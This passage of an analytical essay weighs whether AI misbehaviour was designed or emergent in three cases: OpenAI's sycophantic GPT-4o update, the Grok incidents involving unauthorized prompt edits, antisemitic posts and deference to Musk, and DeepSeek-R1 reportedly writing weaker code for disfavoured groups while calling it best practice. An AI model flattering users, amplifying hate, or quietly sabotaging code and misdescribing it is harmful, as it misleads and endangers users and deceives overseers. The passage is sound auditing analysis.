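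The two versions are hard to reconcile, because a complaint about over-the-top validation is a complaint about sycophancy. Both could be literally true if nobody used the word "sycophancy" in a formal test report, or if the channel was created after the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the channel before the launch but don't date it. OpenAI could settle the point by publishing the date.

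The accounts also differ on what the A/B test showed. OpenAI says the users who tried the model liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day. OpenAI's post lists usage patterns among the things such tests measure, but it doesn't report them for this update. The omission is awkward because, by April, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

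OpenAI's only statement about who was responsible is "We decided to launch." Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but they don't say who gave the final approval or whether that person knew about the Slack channel.

On this evidence, some employees noticed the flattery, but whoever approved the launch trusted the numbers instead. OpenAI more or less concedes this and calls the launch "the wrong call". The claim that the company wanted flattery because it was good for growth is much stronger. It requires someone with authority to have understood that flattery brought people back, and nothing published so far shows that anyone did. The release itself doesn't show this, because a company would want to release the version people return to whether or not it knew why they returned. Marcia Baron's standard of recklessness is easier to meet,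 because OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no test for it, and it overruled the people whose job was to notice such things.

Some retellings attribute a motive anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that performance metrics won out over the testers' impressions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds a purpose to the same facts, saying that management approved the release in order to prioritize engagement metrics. A reader of several such summaries may think that several sources confirm the motive, when all of them depend on one report that never claimed it.

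### The version that came back

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. OpenAI withdrew a version that had apparently increased daily use in tests, which is fair evidence that nobody in charge wanted flattery this strong. The evidence would be stronger if the flattery had been popular, but by then many of OpenAI's most vocal users hated it and were baiting the chatbot into ridiculous answers, so keeping the update would also have hurt the company.

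OpenAI's handling of milder flattery is more revealing. It went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG and which OpenAI's first post described as having "more balanced behavior". But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model* (2026), which reprints a later Wall Street Journal article, also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. GPT-4o stayed the default until August.

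From the end of April, then, OpenAI was knowingly keeping some flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it did so because GG was better than its predecessors at math, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. If this is the whole reason, the flattery would have stayed even if it had brought the company nothing, so a functional explanation fails.

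It may not be the whole reason. Altman had announced that the withdrawn version also improved intelligence, and OpenAI gave up any such gains within a weekend. OpenAI presumably tolerated GG's flattery because few people were complaining about it, which is different from wanting it.

OpenAI was also trying to fix the problem. Schechner and colleagues report that the company declared an internal "code orange" over sycophancy that spring and put more resources into understanding and addressing it. OpenAI says it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

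It's less clear how much OpenAI's managers knew about the harm. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Kashmir Hill said on the podcast Galaxy Brain that OpenAI knew the earlier version was too sycophantic, but she didn't think it realized how bad the effects were.

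Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, gave a harsher assessment, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back had risks and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Around 2020, she had taken part in a debate inside the company over Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology. Her account shows that the company had discussed the general danger years before, but not that the people who restored GG had it in mind.

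By October, OpenAI's leaders knew about GPT-4o's effect on users and the harm it caused, and they kept it. In a public question-and-answer session late that month, Altman said the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but he promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for the time being. OpenAI had already shown that it could remove the model. It withdrew GPT-4o entirely in August, when it introduced GPT-5, then gave it back to paying subscribers after an outcry.

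OpenAI kept GPT-4o because people begged for it. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Offering a model that people must pick from a menu is also more open than making it the default for hundreds of millions of people. But someone the chatbot has convinced that he is a genius is badly placed to judge whether he needs protection from it. OpenAI seems to have accepted this to some degree, since it says it rerouted some conversations to safer models.

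### Growth as a motive

OpenAI wanted more people to use ChatGPT more often. It used internal dashboards to track how much GPT-4o contributed to daily use, and it celebrated that contribution at staff meetings. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that training on user signals had produced "a 'wow' bump". In October, Turley told all employees that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also missed its target of a billion weekly users by then, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

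Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether users return because that shows the product is useful. People do sometimes return because a chatbot is useful, but they also return because it calls them brilliant, and the return rate doesn't show which reason applies.

The strongest evidence of a motive is the memo Altman sent to staff in December 2025. He told them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said the company should top rankings like LM Arena. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had blamed signals of this kind for the flattery, so Altman was asking for more of a known cause of flattery, though not for flattery itself. According to Schechner and colleagues, he thought the company had dealt with the worst of the problem, and a spokeswoman said it balances user feedback with expert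 review so that ChatGPT can be warm without becoming overly agreeable.

That may turn out to be true. But if a later model flatters people again, OpenAI can't call it a surprise the way it could in April. The memo is much less informative about April itself because it was written afterward, just as a document written after the analyst's message was little help in explaining how Wren's guilt trips began.

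### How far to trust a company's post-mortem

Willison (2025), a software developer, called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which reminded him of a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second account describes procedure in detail, but it gives no weights or test scores and doesn't name anyone who took part in the decision. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI can check how much weight a reward signal had, whereas customers can tell for themselves whether a service is working again after an outage.

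OpenAI also wrote it in a hurry, within a week of the rollback, when it had every reason to reassure people. Its admissions need some sorting. Admitting that it had no test for sycophancy makes OpenAI look careless, and a company would rather look careless than manipulative, so this admission does little to distinguish an emergent influence from a designed one. Admitting that testers had doubts and that it launched anyway is more valuable, because it reflects badly on the company under either explanation. (It may have expected an employee to reveal it sooner or later.)

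Later reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries supports the company's account of the cause. They describe teams meeting on the Monday after the launch and concluding that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This is limited confirmation, because employees who learned the cause at that meeting, or from colleagues who were there, aren't independent of the company's own finding. The return rates and the Slack channel are stronger evidence because OpenAI hadn't volunteered them.

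OpenAI's public explanation for retiring GPT-4o in February 2026 also seems incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote that newer models now had the qualities people had liked in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It didn't mention sycophancy or harm. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that, in internal meetings, officials cited the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harmful outcomes as another reason. The published reasons can be accurate but omit the one most relevant to attribution.

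Several records could settle what the post-mortem leaves open:

- the launch approval, with the names of those who gave it and the test results they had read
- the A/B dashboard, including return rates for the users who got the most flattering replies
- the Slack channel, with dates
- the weights of the reward signals before and after the update

Outsiders may eventually see some of OpenAI's records. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports. Lawsuits may reveal more, including those of eight states that allege OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

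OpenAI has also changed how it reports on itself. In September 2026 it disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data, and set out how it would report such incidents in future (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). The company still writes those reports, but in November it began letting four outside organizations evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. If such assessors had been there in April 2025, with access to the product team's records, they could have read the testers' comments before anyone had a reason for presenting them favorably.

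### Later models

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release, even when A/B tests look good. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, a former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if the company had run them earlier, and whether the rollback had worked.

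Many of the later measurements concern mental health more than flattery. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. In October it said that further changes had reduced by 65% the share of replies that didn't fully comply with its mental health guidelines. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. From a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. That estimate doesn't measure how often the chatbot agreed with those users when it shouldn't have.

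*OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026) described GPT-4o as still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, without naming the test. If that is right, the newer models flatter people less, as one would expect if the old training caused the flattery. But a company that had wanted the flattery and later backed down would have produced the same improvement, so the later models are better evidence of what caused the behavior than of what anyone intended.

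The December memo makes a more precise test possible. If user signals caused the flattery, giving them more weight should bring it back unless another part of the reward suppresses it. OpenAI could train versions that differ only in that weight and compare them in long conversations, with memory on and some users seeking validation. These conditions matter because Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to exploit a small minority of users while its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change.

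## Three incidents with Grok in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that answers users publicly on X, the social network Musk also owns. In three incidents in May and July 2025, Grok misbehaved in ways that many people blamed on Musk's politics. xAI gave a different cause each time: an unauthorized edit, old instructions restored by accident, and an inference by the model. The company named nobody and released few records, so outsiders have had to judge these explanations mostly by how Grok behaved.

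### South Africa in answers about baseball

On May 14, a baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, a shortstop for the Baltimore Orioles. Grok supplied them and then delivered a monologue about attacks on white farmers in South Africa, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes. People who asked about HBO Max's new name or a photo of a dog also got replies about a supposed "white genocide". When they complained that this was off topic, Grok apologized and then brought the subject up again. This lasted a few hours.

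Gizmodo and CNBC each confirmed the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), so the screenshots weren't a misleading selection. The pattern also doesn't look like something reinforced by training on users' approval, since hardly anyone who asks about a shortstop wants to read about South African farms.

xAI posted an explanation the next day, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout* reprints. At about 3:15 AM on May 14, someone had modified the bot's system prompt without authorization. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and bypassed the company's review process. Outsiders had already suspected the prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions two computer scientists who pointed out that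 editing it is how someone would change a chatbot very quickly, with no regard for side effects.

Developers can also make a model fixate on one topic by slower methods. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in love stories and in advice on how to spend ten dollars. Anthropic had located the parts of the model that represent the bridge and amplified them. Fixation on one topic is therefore good evidence that somebody intervened on purpose, but it doesn't show how.

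It also doesn't show that the person wanted what happened. xAI's wording would fit an instruction meant for questions about South Africa, which Grok applied to everything. In that case, the person designed the answer about South Africa, but its spread to questions about baseball was emergent. Or the person may have wanted absurd replies, to embarrass Musk. VentureBeat mentions a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a bad experiment as possibilities, and Grok's replies fit all of them.

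The text of the edit might show which of these explanations is right, but xAI never released it, as *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) points out. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the new instructions, including one to be skeptical of mainstream narratives. The Decoder suggests this instruction could explain why Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll on May 15. But Platformer reasonably warns that chatbots make things up when people ask about their prompts.

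### "MechaHitler"

PolitiFact reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added lines to Grok's public prompt telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. By the morning of July 8, users were complaining of a rightward tilt, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). That day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening.

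xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line, which seemed the obvious cause, the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). But the apology xAI posted late on Friday blamed a code update that had accidentally brought back deprecated instructions at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed, and identified three lines: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

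Ablation is a good counterfactual test for this question, but xAI published only its conclusions. Outsiders can check one of them against Grok's posts. xAI said the lines made Grok reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, and Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". If that fully explained the posts, Grok should have stayed fairly civil in civil threads. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which fits the line about giving offense better than the line about matching tone.

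Someone at xAI wrote a line encouraging Grok to offend people, so the provocation was deliberate, at least when that line was new. The praise for Hitler was almost certainly unintended, because it forced the company to switch Grok off and apologize. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models learn from unfiltered online text and don't precisely understand their system prompts. A prompt written to make a model edgy can produce output its author never intended, much as the customer-service assistants tested by Jiang and colleagues exploited people's poverty when told only to sell.

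xAI has less of an excuse for how long it took. In May it had promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock. By its own account it noticed the problem on the morning of July 8, but the update stayed live until about 3 PM.

### Looking up the owner's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9. Two days later, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described asking it "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and telling it to answer in one word. Grok showed its steps. It noted that it had no personal opinions, searched X for Musk's posts on Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas, and answered "Israel". Other users saw similar searches on abortion and immigration. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that a question about the best type of mango produced no such search.

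Willison found no instruction telling Grok to look up Musk's views. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok "knows" xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it looks up Musk's opinion when someone asks for its own. He thought there was a good chance the behavior was unintended.

Grok's responses to different wordings of the question support his explanation. When he asked who "one" should support instead of who "you" support, Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison of arguments on both sides. An instruction to follow Musk on Israel should have affected both versions, whereas an inference from Grok's identity would depend on the word "you". In another user's test, Grok searched for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". That would be surprising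 if Grok had been instructed to consult Musk, but not if it was inferring what its opinion was supposed to be.

These are very few runs, and Grok's answers vary from one run to the next. Three of the four "who do you" examples that Willison mentions included a search for Musk's views. If the true rate were 75% with either wording, a single "who should one" run would still have a 25% chance of not including that search. Five such runs in a row would have only about a one in a thousand chance, so running the prompt five times would have been a more convincing test and taken only a few more minutes.

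The logged search for Musk's posts is stronger evidence than Grok's written explanation for it, because the search is something Grok did. Grok wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". On July 15, xAI gave a somewhat different explanation, saying that Grok reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. If xAI is right, this is close to model-level intent, although nobody has shown that a prediction about the result caused the search.

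The same statement also covered why some people who asked Grok 4 for its surname got the answer "MechaHitler". xAI said that Grok had no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme about it calling itself MechaHitler the week before. By this account, Grok had produced the same word for two different reasons within about a week.

### What the signs can separate

| | White genocide (May) | MechaHitler (July) | Searches for Musk's views (July) |
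|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Within hours of an edit | Within a day of a code update | With a new model |
| Topics | One, in unrelated conversations | Varied, partly with the thread | Many, but only contested ones |
| Effect of the user's wording | Very little | Considerable, by xAI's account | Large |
| Visible steps | None | None | Searches and stated reasons |
| xAI's remedy | Restored the old prompt | Removed the old instructions | Added a line to the prompt and promised to fix the model |

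Sudden onset is a weak sign of intent. Grok's Nazi posts began almost as abruptly as its talk about South Africa, and so did ChatGPT's flattery in April. A sudden onset shows that somebody changed something, but not what they wanted. It also narrows down when the change happened, which helps an investigator choose which records to ask for.

Topic fixation is more useful for telling an inserted instruction from an inference, because something in the question has to prompt an inference. A question about a model's own opinion could well lead it to its owner, but a question about a baseball salary gives it no reason to bring up South Africa.

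However, a more careful edit could produce behavior that looks like the model's own inference. An instruction to check Musk's posts whenever a user asks for Grok's opinion would also have had no effect on the question about mangoes and would have depended on the word "you". The only evidence against such an instruction would have been the single run in which Grok looked up its own statements, and that is weak evidence. The edit in May was easy to spot because it worked so badly. A skillful one might never have made the news, so the known cases probably make deliberate edits look clumsier than they usually are.

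### The unnamed employees

Before the May edit, xAI had already blamed another edit on somebody acting alone. In February, users reading Grok's prompt found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin also said the person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved at any point.

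The February line is the clearest evidence of design in any of these incidents, because its author wrote down what Grok should leave out. It doesn't show whether anyone asked for it. An employee who thinks that shielding Musk "would help" may be guessing at what Musk would like, in which case there may be no order for an investigator to find.

Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, since users had caught the line and xAI had reverted it. Yet one employee had been able to change what Grok told the public about its owner. Three months later, someone changed Grok's instructions again, this time by getting around a review process. xAI didn't say whether that process had existed in February. Either it failed both times, or xAI introduced it after the first incident and someone got around it within three months.

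Both edits also leaned toward views that Musk has expressed in public. Because people made these edits, the shared direction is more suspicious than it would be in a trained behavior. It is consistent with an order from Musk or with employees trying to please him. One person with access can make such an edit, so it means little that nobody has come forward. When asked whether Musk was the rogue employee, Grok replied that the boss wouldn't need to sneak around. Grok's reply isn't evidence of who edited the prompt, but the argument has some merit, because an owner can have his changes approved. The log entry for the edit, with its exact wording and the account that made it, would be better evidence than any of this.

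In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used Grok to undress real people in photos, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Grok's developer, by now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceXSI, says that "bad actors" misused the tool and that it promptly tightened its protections. Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to attract users and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

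Users may have intended the images and the company may have intended the weak safeguards, so blaming one doesn't clear the other. The timing of warnings may matter more. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (MadRobot, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit against Musk and the company alleges that the company ignored warnings from its staff. If those warnings exist and predate the flood of images, they would be evidence that the company knowingly kept the safeguards weak. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that the images broke the country's privacy law and that the company's changes didn't go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). That finding gave the company notice of the problem, even if it had received no earlier warning.

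### What a published prompt lets outsiders check

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covers eight AI developers, of which only xAI and Anthropic published the prompts of their main chatbots. The New York Times used xAI's prompts for an experiment that would be impossible with most of xAI's competitors. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the Times reporters asked Grok 41 questions from a political survey under prompts from different dates.

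One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from May 16, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, after a user complained about a similar answer on X, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. With the July 6 prompt, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right. A version of Grok for businesses, which didn't have these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

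This is better evidence of designed influence than any of the three incidents offers. A person with authority announced what he wanted, a dated change to the instructions followed, and a comparison version shows what the instructions did. But Musk's control was far from complete. About a third of the answers moved to the left, according to the Times, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). Landymore's *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (2026) reports that Grok was still criticizing Musk on X in November 2026, for associating with a Nazi.

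Such a replay works only if the published prompt is the one the company uses. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the published history for the line about offending people who are politically correct, which xAI had blamed for the Nazi posts, and didn't find it. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand, and code elsewhere could evidently add unpublished instructions. If xAI's account is right, anyone who checked GitHub on July 8 would have blamed the wrong instruction.

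Kröger and Barkett propose a check that doesn't depend on the company's honesty. An auditor asks a chatbot the same questions on two dates, collects several answers to each, and converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor then measures how similar the two dates' average answers are. A program tests whether the difference could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the dates many times and counting how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the test flags a change.

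Kröger and Barkett tried this with Grok 4's published prompt and a copy they rewrote with a conservative Christian slant. The test detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons where the prompt stayed the same. However, even a typing error in a prompt can set it off. An auditor who ran it daily on one topic with the 5% threshold should also expect about 18 false alarms a year.

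The test would be most useful alongside the published prompts. If it flagged a lasting change on a day when the prompt stayed the same, something other than the prompt would have caused it. That may have happened after the February edit. The Decoder reports that in April, Grok still wasn't repeating its earlier claim that Musk and Trump were major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspects further training or some other hidden control. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

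### Intent in training

Willison's failure to find an instruction about Musk shows only that the behavior didn't come from the prompts he saw. xAI more or less confirmed this on July 13, when it wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Developers can also put a preference into a model through training, as some people suspect happened with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Training changes billions of numbers, so unlike a prompt, it leaves no instruction that anyone can read. Grok 4 may have learned to defer to Musk because so much online text connects the two, or because someone rewarded answers that matched his views. The prompt and the searches could look exactly the same in both cases.

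Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, encountered this problem when he compared two versions of Grok. Simulated users revealed their politics in conversation and then asked whether abortion should be legal, and he scored the answers from 0 (never) to 10 (always). In February 2026, when Grok 3 took a position, it matched the user's politics, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. By July, Grok 4.3 gave strongly liberal users answers between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how hard they pressed, but it still agreed with strong conservatives, with a score of 0.83.

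An ordinary bias test could easily have missed the change because both versions usually declined to take a position. Counting those refusals as neutral gives averages of 5.10 and 4.72. Timoneda notes that the shift matches Musk's public statements but says outsiders can't observe whether xAI intended it or it was a side effect of other training decisions. The obvious records to request would be the guidelines xAI gave to the people or models that graded Grok's political answers.

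Researchers can still test particular motives. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared 1,614 American politicians' biographies on Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. A program estimated how conservative the writer of each sentence seemed. Nine in ten Republicans had a more conservative-sounding biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with about half of the Democrats, which looks like partisanship.

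If Musk's interests explained the slant, the biographies of Republicans in races where his political committee had spent money should have shifted especially far. The biographies of those 27 Republicans moved by 0.172, against 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without his money, a difference well within the range of chance. Politicians' voting records explained the pattern better. Grokipedia moved the biographies of the most conservative politicians to the right and those of the most liberal to the left, perhaps because the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

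That would be an emergent slant, though the test covers only one narrow kind of favoritism and provides little evidence about whether someone wanted a more conservative encyclopedia overall. Koch and Posztos don't know whether other companies' models would write the biographies the same way. If a model from a company with no connection to Musk stretched the spectrum just as far, there would be little reason to include him in the explanation.

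## DeepSeek-R1 and weaker code for politically sensitive groups

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and lets anyone download it, so outsiders can study it more closely than Grok 4. In November 2025, the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 writes less secure software when its instructions mention places or groups that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If that is right, a developer working for a bank in Tibet could end up with a payment page that is easier to hack without ever learning why.

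The harm here is flawed code rather than a changed belief, but the possible explanations are the same. DeepSeek, or someone with influence over it, may have planted the weakness. It may have emerged from training meant to censor the model. Or it may be an artifact of how CrowdStrike ran its tests.

### CrowdStrike's experiment

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike gave R1 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography, each under 121 versions of a system prompt. The plainest version described R1 only as a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a type of client, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of these additions was relevant to the task. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, and ran a downloaded copy of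 R1 so that filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results.

Another language model rated the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check these ratings, a person at CrowdStrike scored 85 randomly chosen answers. The rating model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With the plain prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. CrowdStrike says the code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but it gives no rates for either group. R1 refused 45% of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost never refused them.

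In one example, R1 wrote a secure program for handling PayPal transactions. When the prompt described the client as a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the code, read users' input in an unsafe way and produced invalid PHP. It still described the code as following "PayPal's best practices". In a later test, it built a Uyghur community website that let anyone open the administrators' page, while a site for a football fan club had milder flaws.

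CrowdStrike's researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Their judgment deserves some weight because a finding of sabotage would have been better advertising for CrowdStrike, which sells protection against risks like this and ends its post by offering a free trial. However, Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, described R1 to Cyber Daily as a "Loyal Language Model".

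### How much of the increase is due to Tibet

The increase from 19% to 27.2% is a relative rise of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Much of it may come from the prompt's mention of an industrial control system rather than Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a September 2025 Washington Post report that covered CrowdStrike's research before the firm published it. According to the Post, 22.8% of R1's answers had flaws when the request mentioned industrial control systems but no particular group. If both figures come from the same data, the mention of Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 percentage points.

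Each version of the prompt got 250 answers, so the 4.4-point gap is a difference of 11 answers (68 against 57). If the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

Some of the differences could also be due to chance, because CrowdStrike tested 120 additions to the plain prompt. If none of them had any effect, a test with the usual 5% threshold would still flag about six, and the worst would reach a rate of around 25% by luck. CrowdStrike says that several differences were statistically significant, but doesn't say which test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects the firm of picking out egregious results, since it published the rate for just one very specific combination.

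CrowdStrike probably has the data to answer him. Its list of additions fits a design that pairs each of 12 types of client with each of 9 places or groups (counting "none" as an option in both), then adds 13 named organizations on their own, for a total of 121. If that was the design, Tibet appeared in 12 versions of the prompt, which together produced 3,000 answers. An average rise of four points over that many answers would be very hard to attribute to chance.

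The same data would allow a check that *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) applied to 30.73 million Python programs. Seven models wrote the programs after being told to take on a country, occupation or gender. The check was a shuffling test like Kröger and Barkett's, which swapped the labels among answers to the same task. Answers typically differed no more between countries than between shuffled labels. Country had initially seemed to matter most only because each country had relatively few answers. The study didn't measure security or test Chinese models, so it doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding.

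*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) measured the security of code that an OpenAI model wrote for different kinds of users. An automatic scanner flagged between 34 and 71 issues per kind of user, compared with 48 when the prompt didn't describe the user. The study found no systematic pattern in these numbers, but someone who reported only the 71 could have claimed a 48% increase.

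CrowdStrike's judge may also have contributed to the measured difference. Random mistakes by a judge tend to hide a difference, but this judge might have been stricter with programs that contained the word "Tibet". The human check was too small to catch this, because it covered only 85 answers across 121 versions, so most versions had one answer checked or none. CrowdStrike could test for this bias by removing the names from the programs and having them judged again.

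### Attempts to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, reports four tests, and sensitive phrases made no noticeable difference in any of them. The first was a smaller version of CrowdStrike's experiment, and the second replaced the judge's scale with yes-or-no questions. The third checked for any decline in R1's general coding ability. The fourth used 282 tasks from CyberSecEval 4, a public collection whose scoring doesn't depend on a language model.

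These results are weak evidence that CrowdStrike was wrong. The smaller version had only 100 answers per phrase, so a real increase from 19% to 27.2% would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. The judge in that test also rated 85% of R1's ordinary code as vulnerable, which left little room for the rate to rise. According to the post itself, CrowdStrike left out many details of its method, and the people who repeated the experiment had no background in security. The CyberSecEval result is the most useful of the four because no judge could have been swayed by a name.

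In the post's tests, R1 worked normally for a fictional company that promoted Falun Gong, and refused only when the prompt also linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". CrowdStrike, however, had seen refusals in 45% of cases without any mention of terrorism. The tasks were different, and the two sets of tests may also have used different copies of the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China differed from those of other models, while the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On sensitive American topics, neither copy's answers differed noticeably from those of other models.

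Booz Allen, an American defense contractor, tested newer models in May 2026. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares code that four Chinese models and one American model wrote for an unspecified user with code they wrote for a US government agency. The table below combines those results with each model's refusal rate from Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

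| Model | Refused tasks on topics sensitive in China | Change in vulnerability score for a US government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 54% | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80% | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8% | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (American) | 2% | −18% |

Booz Allen admits it has no proof the flaws are intentional, but it wrote in the headline of its press release (Booz Allen, 2026) that the models "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code". The company sells AI evaluation and technology services to the government and recommends banning Chinese models from government work.

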